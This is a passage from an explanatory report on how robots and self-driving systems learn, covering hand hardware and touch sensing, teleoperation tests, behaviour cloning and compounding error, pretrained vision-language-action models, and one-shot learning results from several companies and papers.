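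A large network is of little use for driving if it won't fit in the car's memory. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if it stores nothing else. By the post's estimate, the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or nearly 5,000 times as many. A typical server for a leading language model has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 70 times as much as the car.

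The comparison with the brain is very rough. In one study, it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron, so a synapse may correspond to more than one parameter. But nobody has checked how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network. Image-processing networks can use the same pattern detector across a whole picture, while the brain needs separate copies.

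If driving follows something like the Chinchilla formula, a small network needs more data to reach a given performance, and no amount of data can get it past a certain limit. In the corrected formula for language, a model with 32 billion parameters can never match one with 320 billion trained on 6.4 trillion tokens. The size term adds 0.107 to the smaller model's loss, while the size and data terms together add only 0.091 to the larger model's. Those exact numbers shouldn't be applied to cars, but a small driving network could face the same kind of limit.

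Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators, which can be as large as the companies like because they run in data centres. A lack of imagined practice therefore can't explain why self-driving cars need so much data, although the LessWrong post suggests it is a major reason.

But a small final network doesn't necessarily need more real data. Developers can train a large network first, then train a small one to copy it, which is called distillation. Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight language models. A single model one-eighth the size kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement after learning from both the original 200 million tokens and text the ensemble had written. In principle, a car company could train a large network in a data centre, where it would learn efficiently from real driving and then produce as many examples as the small network needs.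 There would still be a limit to how well the small network could drive.

Robots face the same problem in principle, but it isn't always what limits them. The shoelace robot's network would fill only about one-eighteenth of the memory in a Tesla, so a shortage of onboard memory can't be why it needed thousands of demonstrations. A robot doing slow work, such as folding a shirt, could also send its camera images to a larger computer elsewhere and wait for instructions, though a robot catching a falling plate couldn't wait for a slow connection.

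## How much of the robot problem lies in the body

Most robots also have stiff hands with little or no sense of touch. If those hands are the main obstacle, better learning won't help much. Even people struggle when their fingers go numb. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

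Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist whose companies have built machines such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, cites these films in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* as evidence that robots need touch. The woman had the same brain and the same years of practice in both films, so the numb fingertips must explain most of the difference. But she lit the match in the end, so a skilled brain can partly make up for poor sensing, although she could also still feel with the rest of her hand.

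### Human and robot hands

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors | About 17,000, including about 1,000 in each fingertip | 17 in one model, 94 in another |
| Load | About 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg (NASA's Robonaut 2), 4 kg (Shadow) |
| Softness | Soft skin and stretchy tendons | Usually stiff, though soft designs exist |
| Durability | Decades, with self-repair | Jointed fingers wear out too soon for industry |

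The receptor counts and the judgment about jointed fingers come from Brooks, and the robot loads and sensor counts come from Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. Counting sensors probably exaggerates the difference. EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* describes pads that film their own surface moving, so one sensor can cover many points. It also warns that touch sensors lose their calibration as they wear.

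Today's sensors are also fairly crude. A fingertip module described in ETN's *Melexis tuo tuntoaistin robotin sormenpäähän* measures pressing forces of up to 15 newtons and sideways forces of up to 4 newtons. Sideways forces show when an object is starting to slip. The module's stated accuracy is 10% of the full range, so a pressing-force reading could be off by 1.5 newtons, about the weight of an apple.

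Weak grip is the easiest of these problems to fix. Robonaut 2 and the Shadow hand are older designs, and Boston Dynamics' new four-fingered hand for its Atlas humanoid reportedly grips harder than a person. Making a hand strong, durable and cheap at once is much harder. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Hands that copy the human shape tend to be fragile or expensive, and often both.

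Soft hands may eventually last longer. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) reports air-powered textile parts rated for millions of cycles. A robot that grasped something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would reach a million cycles in about 139 days.

### How softness corrects mistakes

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains that picking up a glass is hard because the robot has to work out exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them by the right amount. Soft fingers allow more error in the last two steps.

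Contact between a finger and an object behaves roughly like a spring. If the finger moves x metres too far, the extra force is

F = kx

where k is the stiffness. At 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of 2 millimetres adds 20 newtons, about the weight of 2 kg. With a fingertip 20 times softer, the same error adds only 1 newton. A soft finger also moulds itself to the object, so it can hold on even if it lands slightly off target.

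Speed makes errors worse. If a hand of mass m hits an object at speed v, the spring has to absorb all the energy of its motion, so ½mv² = ½kx². Combining this with F = kx gives the peak force:

F = v√(km)

A 2 kg hand moving at 10 centimetres a second, with the same stiffness of 10,000, hits with a peak force of about 14 newtons. Slowing down tenfold cuts that to 1.4. Making the contact 100 times softer has the same effect with no loss of speed. (This leaves out any further push from the motor.)

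Many robots therefore avoid damage by moving slowly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) notes that Atlas moves very slowly when it grasps car parts but gracefully when it touches only the floor.

Engineers can also make a stiff arm behave as if it were soft. For an arm to write on a whiteboard, they program an imaginary spring that is soft towards the board and stiff along it, which keeps the pressure steady while the pen draws accurate lines. This works well but requires detailed knowledge of the robot and the task. Some newer motors have adjustable springiness built in, and the current they draw shows how much force they are applying. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered them, says robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes during reinforcement learning.

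Softness should therefore reduce the data a robot needs, because more of the movements it might try will work and fewer will break something. To measure the reduction, researchers would have to train the same policy on a soft hand and a stiff one. But a soft finger is harder to position precisely because it bends under load.

### Brooks's case for touch data

Brooks's 2025 argument starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems usually receive sound already split into frequency bands by a technique that telephone engineers developed. Image networks receive pixels arranged in a grid, and language models receive tokens.

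People have never had a common way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks therefore thinks companies such as Figure and Tesla, which were planning to train humanoids mainly on video of people working, were collecting the wrong data. He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Their policies react to each moment's sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

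Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed for intelligent force control. *TouchWorld* (2026) lists slip, grasp stability, contact force and insertion progress as hard to judge by sight.

But people's reliance on touch doesn't show that robots need it for the same tasks. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, set 15 household challenges that he thought would defeat robots with simple grippers and no touch. He wrote in the original list, published by IEEE Spectrum, that using a key would take difficult finger work and precise force. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15, including a version of the key task, using only cameras and two-fingered grippers. Holson conceded he had been "wrong on all those counts", according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins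 humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains how this was possible. Cameras on the robot's wrists show its rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, so the network can judge force from the images.

This is evidence against Brooks's claim that a robot needs touch sensors for such work, but weaker evidence against his wider argument. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52%, and Holson says a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. The training data also came from people steering the robot, not from video of people using their own hands, so the results are little evidence for or against the plans of Figure and Tesla.

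Later experiments suggest that touch is very useful during training. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), researchers trained one policy with touch sensors, then trained a second, which had only cameras, to imitate it. The camera-only policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the policy with touch sensors and 61.5% for one trained without any help from touch. It therefore gained 89% of the improvement from touch. On four real-world tasks, this kind of training raised success from 50% to 72.5%.

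The way a network uses touch matters too. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports 77.5% average success on six tasks with 50 demonstrations of each. Among competing designs that also used touch without earlier policy training with it, the best averaged 45.2% with the same demonstrations. This fits Brooks's point about getting the signal into the right form, but suggests that researchers are already making progress on it.

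### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, can separate the limits of a robot's body from the limits of its learning. If a person can do a task through the robot after a few hours of practice, the hardware must be good enough, and the problem lies in the robot's control.

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago "if teleoperated". He adds that even simple robots working alone still can't match a human operator. Patel claims in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to operate any humanoid or robot arm within hours, though he cites no measurements.

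*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms on ten tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. Each combination of task and method had 40 trials.

| Method | Success over 400 trials | Time compared with bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 99% | Same |
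| Virtual-reality controls | 77% | 6 to 17 times as long |
| Moving a copy of the arms, with no force feedback | 82% | 5 to 12 times |
| Moving a copy of the arms, with force feedback | 90% | 4 to 10 times |
| Force feedback plus learned guidance | 98.5% | 4 to 9 times |

The hardware was therefore good enough for all ten tasks, but only at a fraction of human speed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that autonomous robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The tasks differ, but the similar range suggests that poor learning isn't the main reason robots are slow. A robot trained to copy slow demonstrations will also tend to be slow.

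These results don't confirm Patel's "within hours", because Zhou and colleagues recruited operators with more than three months' experience. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) reports on people at an earlier stage of practice. On their fourth attempt at a delicate task with an eye instrument, they took a median of 111 seconds by teleoperation and 37 by hand. The gap was shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt, so four attempts were too few to show where it would settle. Teleoperation did have the advantage of moving the instrument along a path about a quarter shorter.

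Passing the test doesn't explain why control is missing. The operator has spent a lifetime seeing and handling things, so the robot might learn inefficiently or might just have had too little experience. Physical Intelligence's results do show how much software can affect performance on the same hardware. The robot succeeded 52% of the time with the company's robot pretraining, but never when the company skipped that step and fine-tuned an ordinary vision-and-language model instead.

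### Where the test fails

If an operator fails, the hardware may still be good enough, because the operator also has to cope with delayed signals, restricted camera views and controls that may not match the robot's hand. Zhou and colleagues' learned guidance made the controls harder to move in directions that had led to failure in earlier recordings, and success rose from 90% to 98.5% with no change to the robot's hands. Those recordings covered the same ten tasks, however, so the guidance might help less with new ones.

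The lack of touch is a common cause of failure. Zhou and colleagues say that operators without force feedback often triggered emergency stops by hitting things too hard. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) tested nine operators with and without touch feedback. The feedback raised success on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. With it, operators moved an egg faster but took 40% longer to pass an object from one hand to the other. In *SwapBot* (2026), a system that showed contact forces to its 12 operators helped them with brushing and cutting, but it also let them swap the robot's tools, which may explain some of the improvement.

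Precise work remains difficult even with better controls. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices picked up a peg on every attempt but inserted it only 52% of the time with the new force-aware system and 64% with a simpler one, a difference of only three attempts at 25 attempts per method. They completed a task with a tube 72% of the time.

Some tasks are impossible for a particular robot whoever controls it. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. Teleoperation is a poor test of whether a robot's body can do fast tasks. One challenge in Holson's newer list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is to catch a thrown egg. An operator working several times slower than usual would probably miss, even if the robot's motors were quick enough.

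### What limits which tasks

Learning appears to be the main limit on slow, light household work. Rivière and Denain say the biggest obstacle for most uses is transfer to new objects, places and tasks. The shoelace robot is another example of a learning limit, since its operators tied thousands of bows with the same arms. Hardware matters more when a job needs a strong grip, a hand of a particular shape or years of heavy use. Precise insertion seems to need improvements in both learning and hardware.

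| Task | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading peanut butter or turning a sock inside out | Operators can do it, but the trained robot is unreliable | Learning |
| Folding laundry in many different homes | Robots can fold, but homes and clothes vary | Learning |
| Fitting a peg with a robot hand | Novice operators fail about four times in ten | Both |
| Connecting cables inside a cramped PC case | Robots have plugged cables into exposed ports, but none had tried the full task by February 2026 | Probably both |
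| Turning a shirt sleeve the right way out | The gripper doesn't fit | Hardware, though a narrower gripper might be enough |
| Years of factory work with jointed fingers | The fingers aren't durable enough | Hardware |
| Catching a thrown egg | Teleoperation is too slow to test it | Unknown |

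## How robots learn from demonstrations

When learning is what limits a robot, developers usually begin with demonstrations. Benjie Holson described the standard recipe to Scientific American: somebody operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings. The simplest way to do this is behaviour cloning, which has four steps:

1. An operator does the task through the robot, which stores what its cameras show and how its arms move. At 30 readings a second, a 30-second demonstration gives 900 readings.
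2. The developers pair each observation with the action the operator took at that moment.
3. Training adjusts a network until its output for each observation is close to the operator's action.
4. The robot feeds live camera images to the network, carries out the action that comes out, and repeats this with the new images.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes this average as small as possible:

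(1/n) × Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Each of the n pairs consists of an observation oᵢ and the operator's action aᵢ, and the loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the operator's. Training a network to label photographs works the same way. Running the policy is different because a wrong movement, unlike a wrong label, changes what the robot's cameras show from then on.

### How small errors grow

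Suppose the shoelace robot closes its gripper a few millimetres from where it should, and the lace starts to slide out. Skilled operators rarely let this happen, so few recordings contain anything similar. The network's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, which may leave the lace in a position even less like those in the recordings. Researchers call this process, in which one error leads to another, compounding error.

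Long tasks are hard even without this effect. If a robot has a chance p of ruining the task at each of T steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is

(1 − p)^T

A robot with a 1% chance of failing at each of 100 steps completes the task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per step. For a task ten times as long, the rate must be about 0.01%.

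This calculation is too harsh in one way, since a robot can often recover from a mistake. It is too generous in another, since the chance of a mistake goes up after the first one. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

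J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of doing the task, where each step costs at most 1, and π* is the demonstrator's policy. ε is how often the trained policy acts differently from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator reached.

Until its first mistake, the robot is in the same kinds of situation as the demonstrator, so the chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most εT. After that, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

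With ε at 1% and T at 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which guarantees nothing because the task has only 100 steps. If errors didn't lead to more errors, the expected extra cost would be εT, or 1.

The bound describes the worst case, but real learners can come close to it. Ross and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, and it gets 1% of its predictions wrong. When it uses its own predictions instead, one error can make all the later predictions wrong until a second error cancels the first. By the formula they cite, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

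This is why a low error on recorded demonstrations is a poor guide to how well a robot will do. In many tasks, however, small errors do little harm. A robot wiping a table can be a centimetre off for the whole job without the error growing.

### Correcting the robot where it goes wrong

One solution is to collect training data in the situations the robot itself gets into. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers train the first policy on ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs that policy, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in testing.

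For a suitable number of rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available policy in the situations the robot reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can always bring a drifting car back into its lane within three steps, u is about 3. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the extra cost is about 3 plus the constant, compared with up to 100 for behaviour cloning.

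The improvement depends on mistakes being fixable. If a robot drops a plate, no expert can undo it, so u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to εT². The number of rounds needed also grows nearly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes unlimited data in every round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't generally have.

Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The expert for Mario was a planning program, which can supply actions for any number of situations. This is harder for a person, who would have to say exactly how they would have moved a robot's arms at each moment of an attempt they weren't controlling. A more practical version lets the operator take over when the robot is about to fail and records what they do.

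Operators can also put recoveries into ordinary demonstrations, which the shortest of the shirt-hanging recordings may have lacked.

### Predicting several actions at once

Many current policies output a series of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. The shoelace robot's policy outputs a full second of movement. If a task takes 100 actions and each chunk contains ten, the policy makes ten decisions instead of 100. With a 1% chance of failure per decision, it would succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%.

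The real gain is smaller, because ten actions are harder to predict than one. The robot also can't react to anything that happens partway through a chunk unless it can interrupt the movement. But chunks keep the arm moving when a large network takes longer to calculate than the gap between one action and the next. Physical Intelligence released a system in June 2025 designed to keep large models fast and precise despite such delays.

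Another problem is that people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the operators reach past a cup 10 centimetres to the left of its centre, and half reach past it 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to minimise the squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup.

Diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, as the shoelace robot does. Different noise leads to different movements, so the robot may go left one time and right the next. A flow policy works similarly but has a simpler training rule. Take a chunk of actions a from a demonstration, some random noise z, and a number s between 0 and 1, and mix them:

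x = (1 − s)z + sa

The network receives x, s and the camera images, and learns to output a − z, the direction from the noise to the actions. At run time, the robot sets x to fresh noise and moves it in small steps, each in the direction the network gives. The first steps point towards a blend of left and right, but once x has drifted towards one side, the later steps take it the rest of the way.

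These methods copy the range of what operators do more faithfully than plain averaging does, but they don't give the robot a way to respond when the lace slips and no recording covers it.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Robot foundation models address that problem by training on much broader data first. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that already handled text and images and trained it to output robot actions. RT-2 had billions of parameters, while its predecessor RT-1 had 35 million. In one test, researchers asked the robot to move a can of Coca-Cola to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can to her photograph. The robot data didn't include Taylor Swift, so the model must have learned to recognize her from internet data.

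RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA takes in text, images and information about the robot and outputs a series of actions, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. Some newer VLAs have a separate part for movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

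Pretraining can greatly reduce the data needed for a new task. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data per task for most of Holson's household challenges, including about eight for turning a sock inside out, while the shoelace robot had an estimated 43 hours. On average, the robots got 72% of the way through the household tasks, compared with 9% without robot pretraining. But the nine hours exclude the pretraining data, and the average success rate of 52% is too low for most uses.

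Other results point the same way:

- NVIDIA gave two versions of its robot model 30 demonstrations per task in a simulated test. The older one, GR00T N1, succeeded 17.4% of the time and the newer one, N1.5, 47.5%. The versions also differ in design, so the gain may not all come from pretraining.
- Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, changed the tablecloth and lighting in four real-world tasks. Average success was 2.5% without pretraining on video of people and 67.5% with it.
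- Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model averages 99% on simple tasks where previous models reached 64%, with one hour of robot data for each result.

If the GEN-1 tasks had 100 independent steps, the failure rate per step would have had to fall from about 0.45% to 0.01%. These are the company's own figures, though.

Sources disagree somewhat about what pretraining is good for. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. But Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a company post from August 2026, cites research in which policies trained from scratch could match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model, given enough data covering the task. These findings can both be true, since pretraining may mainly reduce the number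 of demonstrations a robot needs without raising the best performance it could reach.

The latest models may need no new demonstrations for some tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model performs as well as fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks. The model could also use unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it folded laundry with a type of robot for which there was no laundry data. The company calls these "the first signs" of recombining old skills to solve new problems. But fine-tuning is still normal practice. In October, the company announced a service for outside developers, who upload data and fine-tune a model for their own application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

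### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Training on demonstrations alone does not reward a policy for doing better than the demonstrator, whereas reinforcement learning rewards success and speed directly. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the robot in the situations it actually reaches, but no expert provides the right action, so the robot has to learn it from the reward.

Developers therefore often train a policy on demonstrations first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy that sometimes succeeds, but a robot moving at random might never thread a lace and so never receive a reward. Physical Intelligence took this approach with π*0.6 in November 2025 to improve success rates and throughput. ByteDance's GR-RL passes laces through a shoe's eyelets 83% of the time, according to Rivière and Denain, though about five times slower than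 a person and with no evidence that it works on other shoes.

Collecting this data still takes work. Somebody has to put the shoe back after each attempt, or build a machine to do it, and the robot needs a reliable way to detect whether it succeeded. Its hands also wear out. The demonstration count for a policy trained this way can look low because it leaves out thousands of attempts by the robot.

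### One demonstration with a built-in plan

A different approach is to build in so much structure that the robot has little left to learn. This was the method behind the 1,000 tasks mentioned at the start of this report. Earlier systems that learned many tasks used far more data. RT-1 had about 130,000 demonstrations for 744 tasks, or about 175 per task, and an earlier Google system, BC-Z, had about 26,000 for 100 tasks, or about 260 per task.

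Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, divided each task into getting the hand into position and then doing the work. To plug something in, for example, a robot can approach the socket in many ways, but the final push has to be accurate. Their system, MT3, does a new task as follows:

1. It uses the written instruction to find stored demonstrations of the same skill, such as opening an oven door downwards.
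2. It compares the object's shape and position with those in the demonstrations and picks the closest match.
3. It works out how the object has moved or turned since the demonstration, and moves the hand to the corresponding starting position.
4. It replays the recorded hand movements without looking again.

MT3 can add a task by storing one more recording, without retraining. It also largely avoids compounding error because it doesn't choose a new action at every step.

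The researchers first compared five designs in 3,450 trials with a one-armed robot. One was ordinary behaviour cloning. The other four split the task in two and used either cloning or a stored demonstration for each part. MT3, which uses stored demonstrations for both, did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the others did with 50. With fewer than ten demonstrations, splitting the task cut the data needed roughly tenfold. (Each success rate came from only 36 trials with familiar objects and 24 with new ones, so small differences mean little.)

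They then recorded one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, or about a minute per task. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 trials on these tasks, with the objects moved, turned by up to 45 degrees and surrounded by clutter. It succeeded 68% of the time on 100 tasks with objects it had no demonstration for.

The 1,000 tasks are less varied than they sound. Unzipping a round pink handbag and unzipping a different bag count as two tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks into 534 skills of 31 broad types, such as opening, inserting and folding. Each task is also a single interaction with one object, so it is much shorter than tying a shoelace.

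MT3's failures mostly came from its built-in assumptions. It often ignored small features, such as a kettle's spout, and could turn its hand 180 degrees the wrong way. It couldn't correct a plug that was a millimetre out of line, or adjust its grip as a cloth moved. If a new object needed a movement halfway between two recorded ones, MT3 had to choose one of them. About a fifth of its failures on the 1,000 tasks involved an object already in the gripper, often because the object sat at a different angle than in the demonstration.

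Ordinary behaviour cloning improved faster as the data grew. It also benefited from variety, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake the split designs eventually, although it hadn't by 50 demonstrations per task. Like other strong priors, the two-part split saves a lot of data at first but can limit what the robot learns later.

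### One demonstration with a large pretrained model

In August 2026, two companies reported robots that learn from one demonstration with much less built-in structure. These robots rely instead on large-scale pretraining, and they react to what happens during the task.

According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, GEN-1.5 developed the ability to learn from examples in its input during more than eight months of pretraining, without being trained specifically to do so. Developers can also place two demonstrations in the input, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, and the model will do one after the other, adding connecting movements that neither recording contains.

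The company also tested how little further training the model needs. After one parameter update on one minute of data, the model succeeded 66.5% of the time on a task held out of pretraining. Ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. The company compares this to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, the single demonstration mostly selects among abilities the model already has, and most of the learning happened in pretraining.

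Skild AI trained its model S1 from the start to learn from demonstrations. During pretraining, S1's only description of each task was a demonstration, which might show a different room, viewpoint or body. It couldn't succeed just by copying the movements, so it had to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do. In one test, a person filmed themselves potting a plant, and S1 began the task 11 minutes after the filming started. The company says S1 had never trained on this task. Other new tasks, such as making pour-over coffee, took up to ten minutes.

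Skild AI also compared showing a model a video of a task with giving it written instructions. After 100,000 hours of pretraining, the version given a video completed 66% of the steps in new tasks, compared with 9% for the version given instructions. The instructed version needed about 380 demonstrations of a task to match the video version, and it reached 86% with 2,000. But on familiar tasks, after only 1,000 hours of pretraining, written instructions worked better, at 53% compared with 43% for video. So video may work better than written instructions only once a model has had enough pretraining to interpret the video.

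S1's 66% success rate makes the robot sound much better at long tasks than it is. The rate is an average over steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If every step had a 66% chance of success and failures were independent, the robot alone would finish a ten-step task 1.6% of the time. Some steps are easier than others, so the true figure could be higher.

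| System | Data for the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Shoelace robot (Zhao and colleagues) | 5,133 demonstrations | 70%, or 40% with the shoe at an angle and the laces left as they fell |
| Household challenges (Physical Intelligence) | Under 9 hours for most tasks | 52% |
| GEN-1 (Generalist AI) | 1 hour of robot data | 99% |
| GR00T N1.5, simulated (NVIDIA) | 30 demonstrations | 47.5% |
| GEN-1.5 (Generalist AI) | About 50 demonstrations | 83% |
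| GEN-1.5 (Generalist AI) | 1 demonstration | 59% |
| S1 (Skild AI) | 1 video | 66% of steps, with help after failures |
| MT3 (Dreczkowski and colleagues) | 1 demonstration | 78% |

The tasks range from a few seconds to several minutes, so the table isn't a ranking. Companies also chose most of the tasks and did their own testing. One exception is Holson's challenges, which Physical Intelligence didn't choose, and its success rate on them is among the lowest. A new setting can require far more data than a new task in a familiar setting. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data.

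### How people imitate

People and other animals can also learn from very few demonstrations. Dreczkowski and colleagues cite studies in which primates learned to handle objects from fewer than five demonstrations and rodents learned from fewer than ten. These counts exclude what the animals could already do, just as the count of one demonstration for GEN-1.5 excludes its pretraining. Imitation in people differs from behaviour cloning in several ways that could reduce the data people need.

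The clearest difference is that people look for the goal behind a movement. In an experiment the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something with a toy and fail. One toy was a small dumbbell that could be pulled apart. The adult pulled at the ends, but one hand slipped off. Children who saw only this failed attempt tended to pull the dumbbell apart when they got it, much as children who had seen the adult succeed did. Children who saw a mechanical device make the same movements generally didn't.

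A robot trained by behaviour cloning on those failed attempts would learn to let its hand slip. But the children had probably pulled many toys apart before, so they may have needed only a hint about what to try. Some pretrained robots now do something similar. In one of Skild AI's examples, the demonstrator drops an egg too early, while S1 does the same step with a controlled movement. In another, the demonstrator waters a plant with a watering can, and the robot does it with a cup of water because that's all it has. The company picked these examples, so they don't show how often S1 identifies the goal correctly.

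People can also learn from instructions, and one sentence can explain what many demonstrations might leave unclear. A child who is told to "keep the loop small" learns which feature of a bow matters. Instructions have limits for physical skills, though. Physical Intelligence points out that even an expert's advice on playing the violin is little more than a starting point, because the student still has to practise. Bazzini and colleagues' knot experiment suggests that practice works best when it alternates with demonstrations.

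Part of the benefit may come from watching again after a failed attempt, when the learner knows which part to look at. A good teacher similarly watches the student and corrects the mistakes they actually make, which is close to what DAgger does. The roboticist Behnke notes in *How robots learn from few data* that people operating robots remotely recognise when something is going wrong and quickly find another way. A learner who can do that has less need to see a demonstration of every possible failure.

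Finally, people choose what to practise. A pianist who keeps stumbling over two bars will repeat those bars, while someone recording 5,000 demonstrations of tying shoelaces may record the easy first crossing as often as the difficult last pull. Google DeepMind's DemoStart also chooses some of its practice when it moves on to harder situations. But its developers chose the tasks and defined success, whereas a child who wants to tie their own shoes can work out both for themselves.

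## Where robot data comes from and what more of it buys

If each step towards more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data, as Holson suspects, developers will need far more than they have now. Ken Goldberg calls the shortage a "100,000-year data gap". He told UC Berkeley News that he got the figure by estimating how long one person would take to read all the text on the internet, which he equates with the text used to train language models.

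We can get close to his figure using Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Reading them nonstop at 240 words a minute would take about 89,000 years.

The comparison treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot data, for no particular reason. An hour of reading covers 14,400 words, while a robot with four cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second, records 432,000 images an hour. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because training them is more complex. But a person reaches adulthood after about 105,000 waking hours, roughly one 8,000th of Goldberg's total, so the amount a robot needs depends heavily on how it learns.

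Collecting the data with many robots at once would also shorten the time needed. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. But 10,000 robots recording 20 hours a day would reach the total in about 12 years, and 100,000 robots would reach it in about 1.2. If people operated the robots, their labour would cost about $17.5 billion at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. By the estimate given earlier, Tesla's customers have already driven 333 million hours with its self-driving software, 38% of Goldberg's total.

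### When another hour adds little

Those robots could reach 877 million hours and still have poor data. Suppose a job consists of 1,000 equally common situations, and each recording captures one at random. After n recordings, the expected number of different situations captured is

1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000))

The first 1,000 recordings capture about 632 situations, and 5,000 capture about 993. The next 5,000 add only about 7. Real situations aren't equally common, so rare ones would keep turning up for longer. But a second robot doing the same job in the same warehouse would still mostly record repeats.

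Experiments support this. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hu and others in which robots coped better with new settings as the number of objects and places in training grew, but extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues compared adding hours of training video with and without adding new tasks and places. They pretrained models on egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, then fine-tuned them on simulated robot demonstrations. In one series, variety grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 places at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 places at 5,000 hours. The other series covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 places from the start, so extra hours added only more examples of the same tasks and places.

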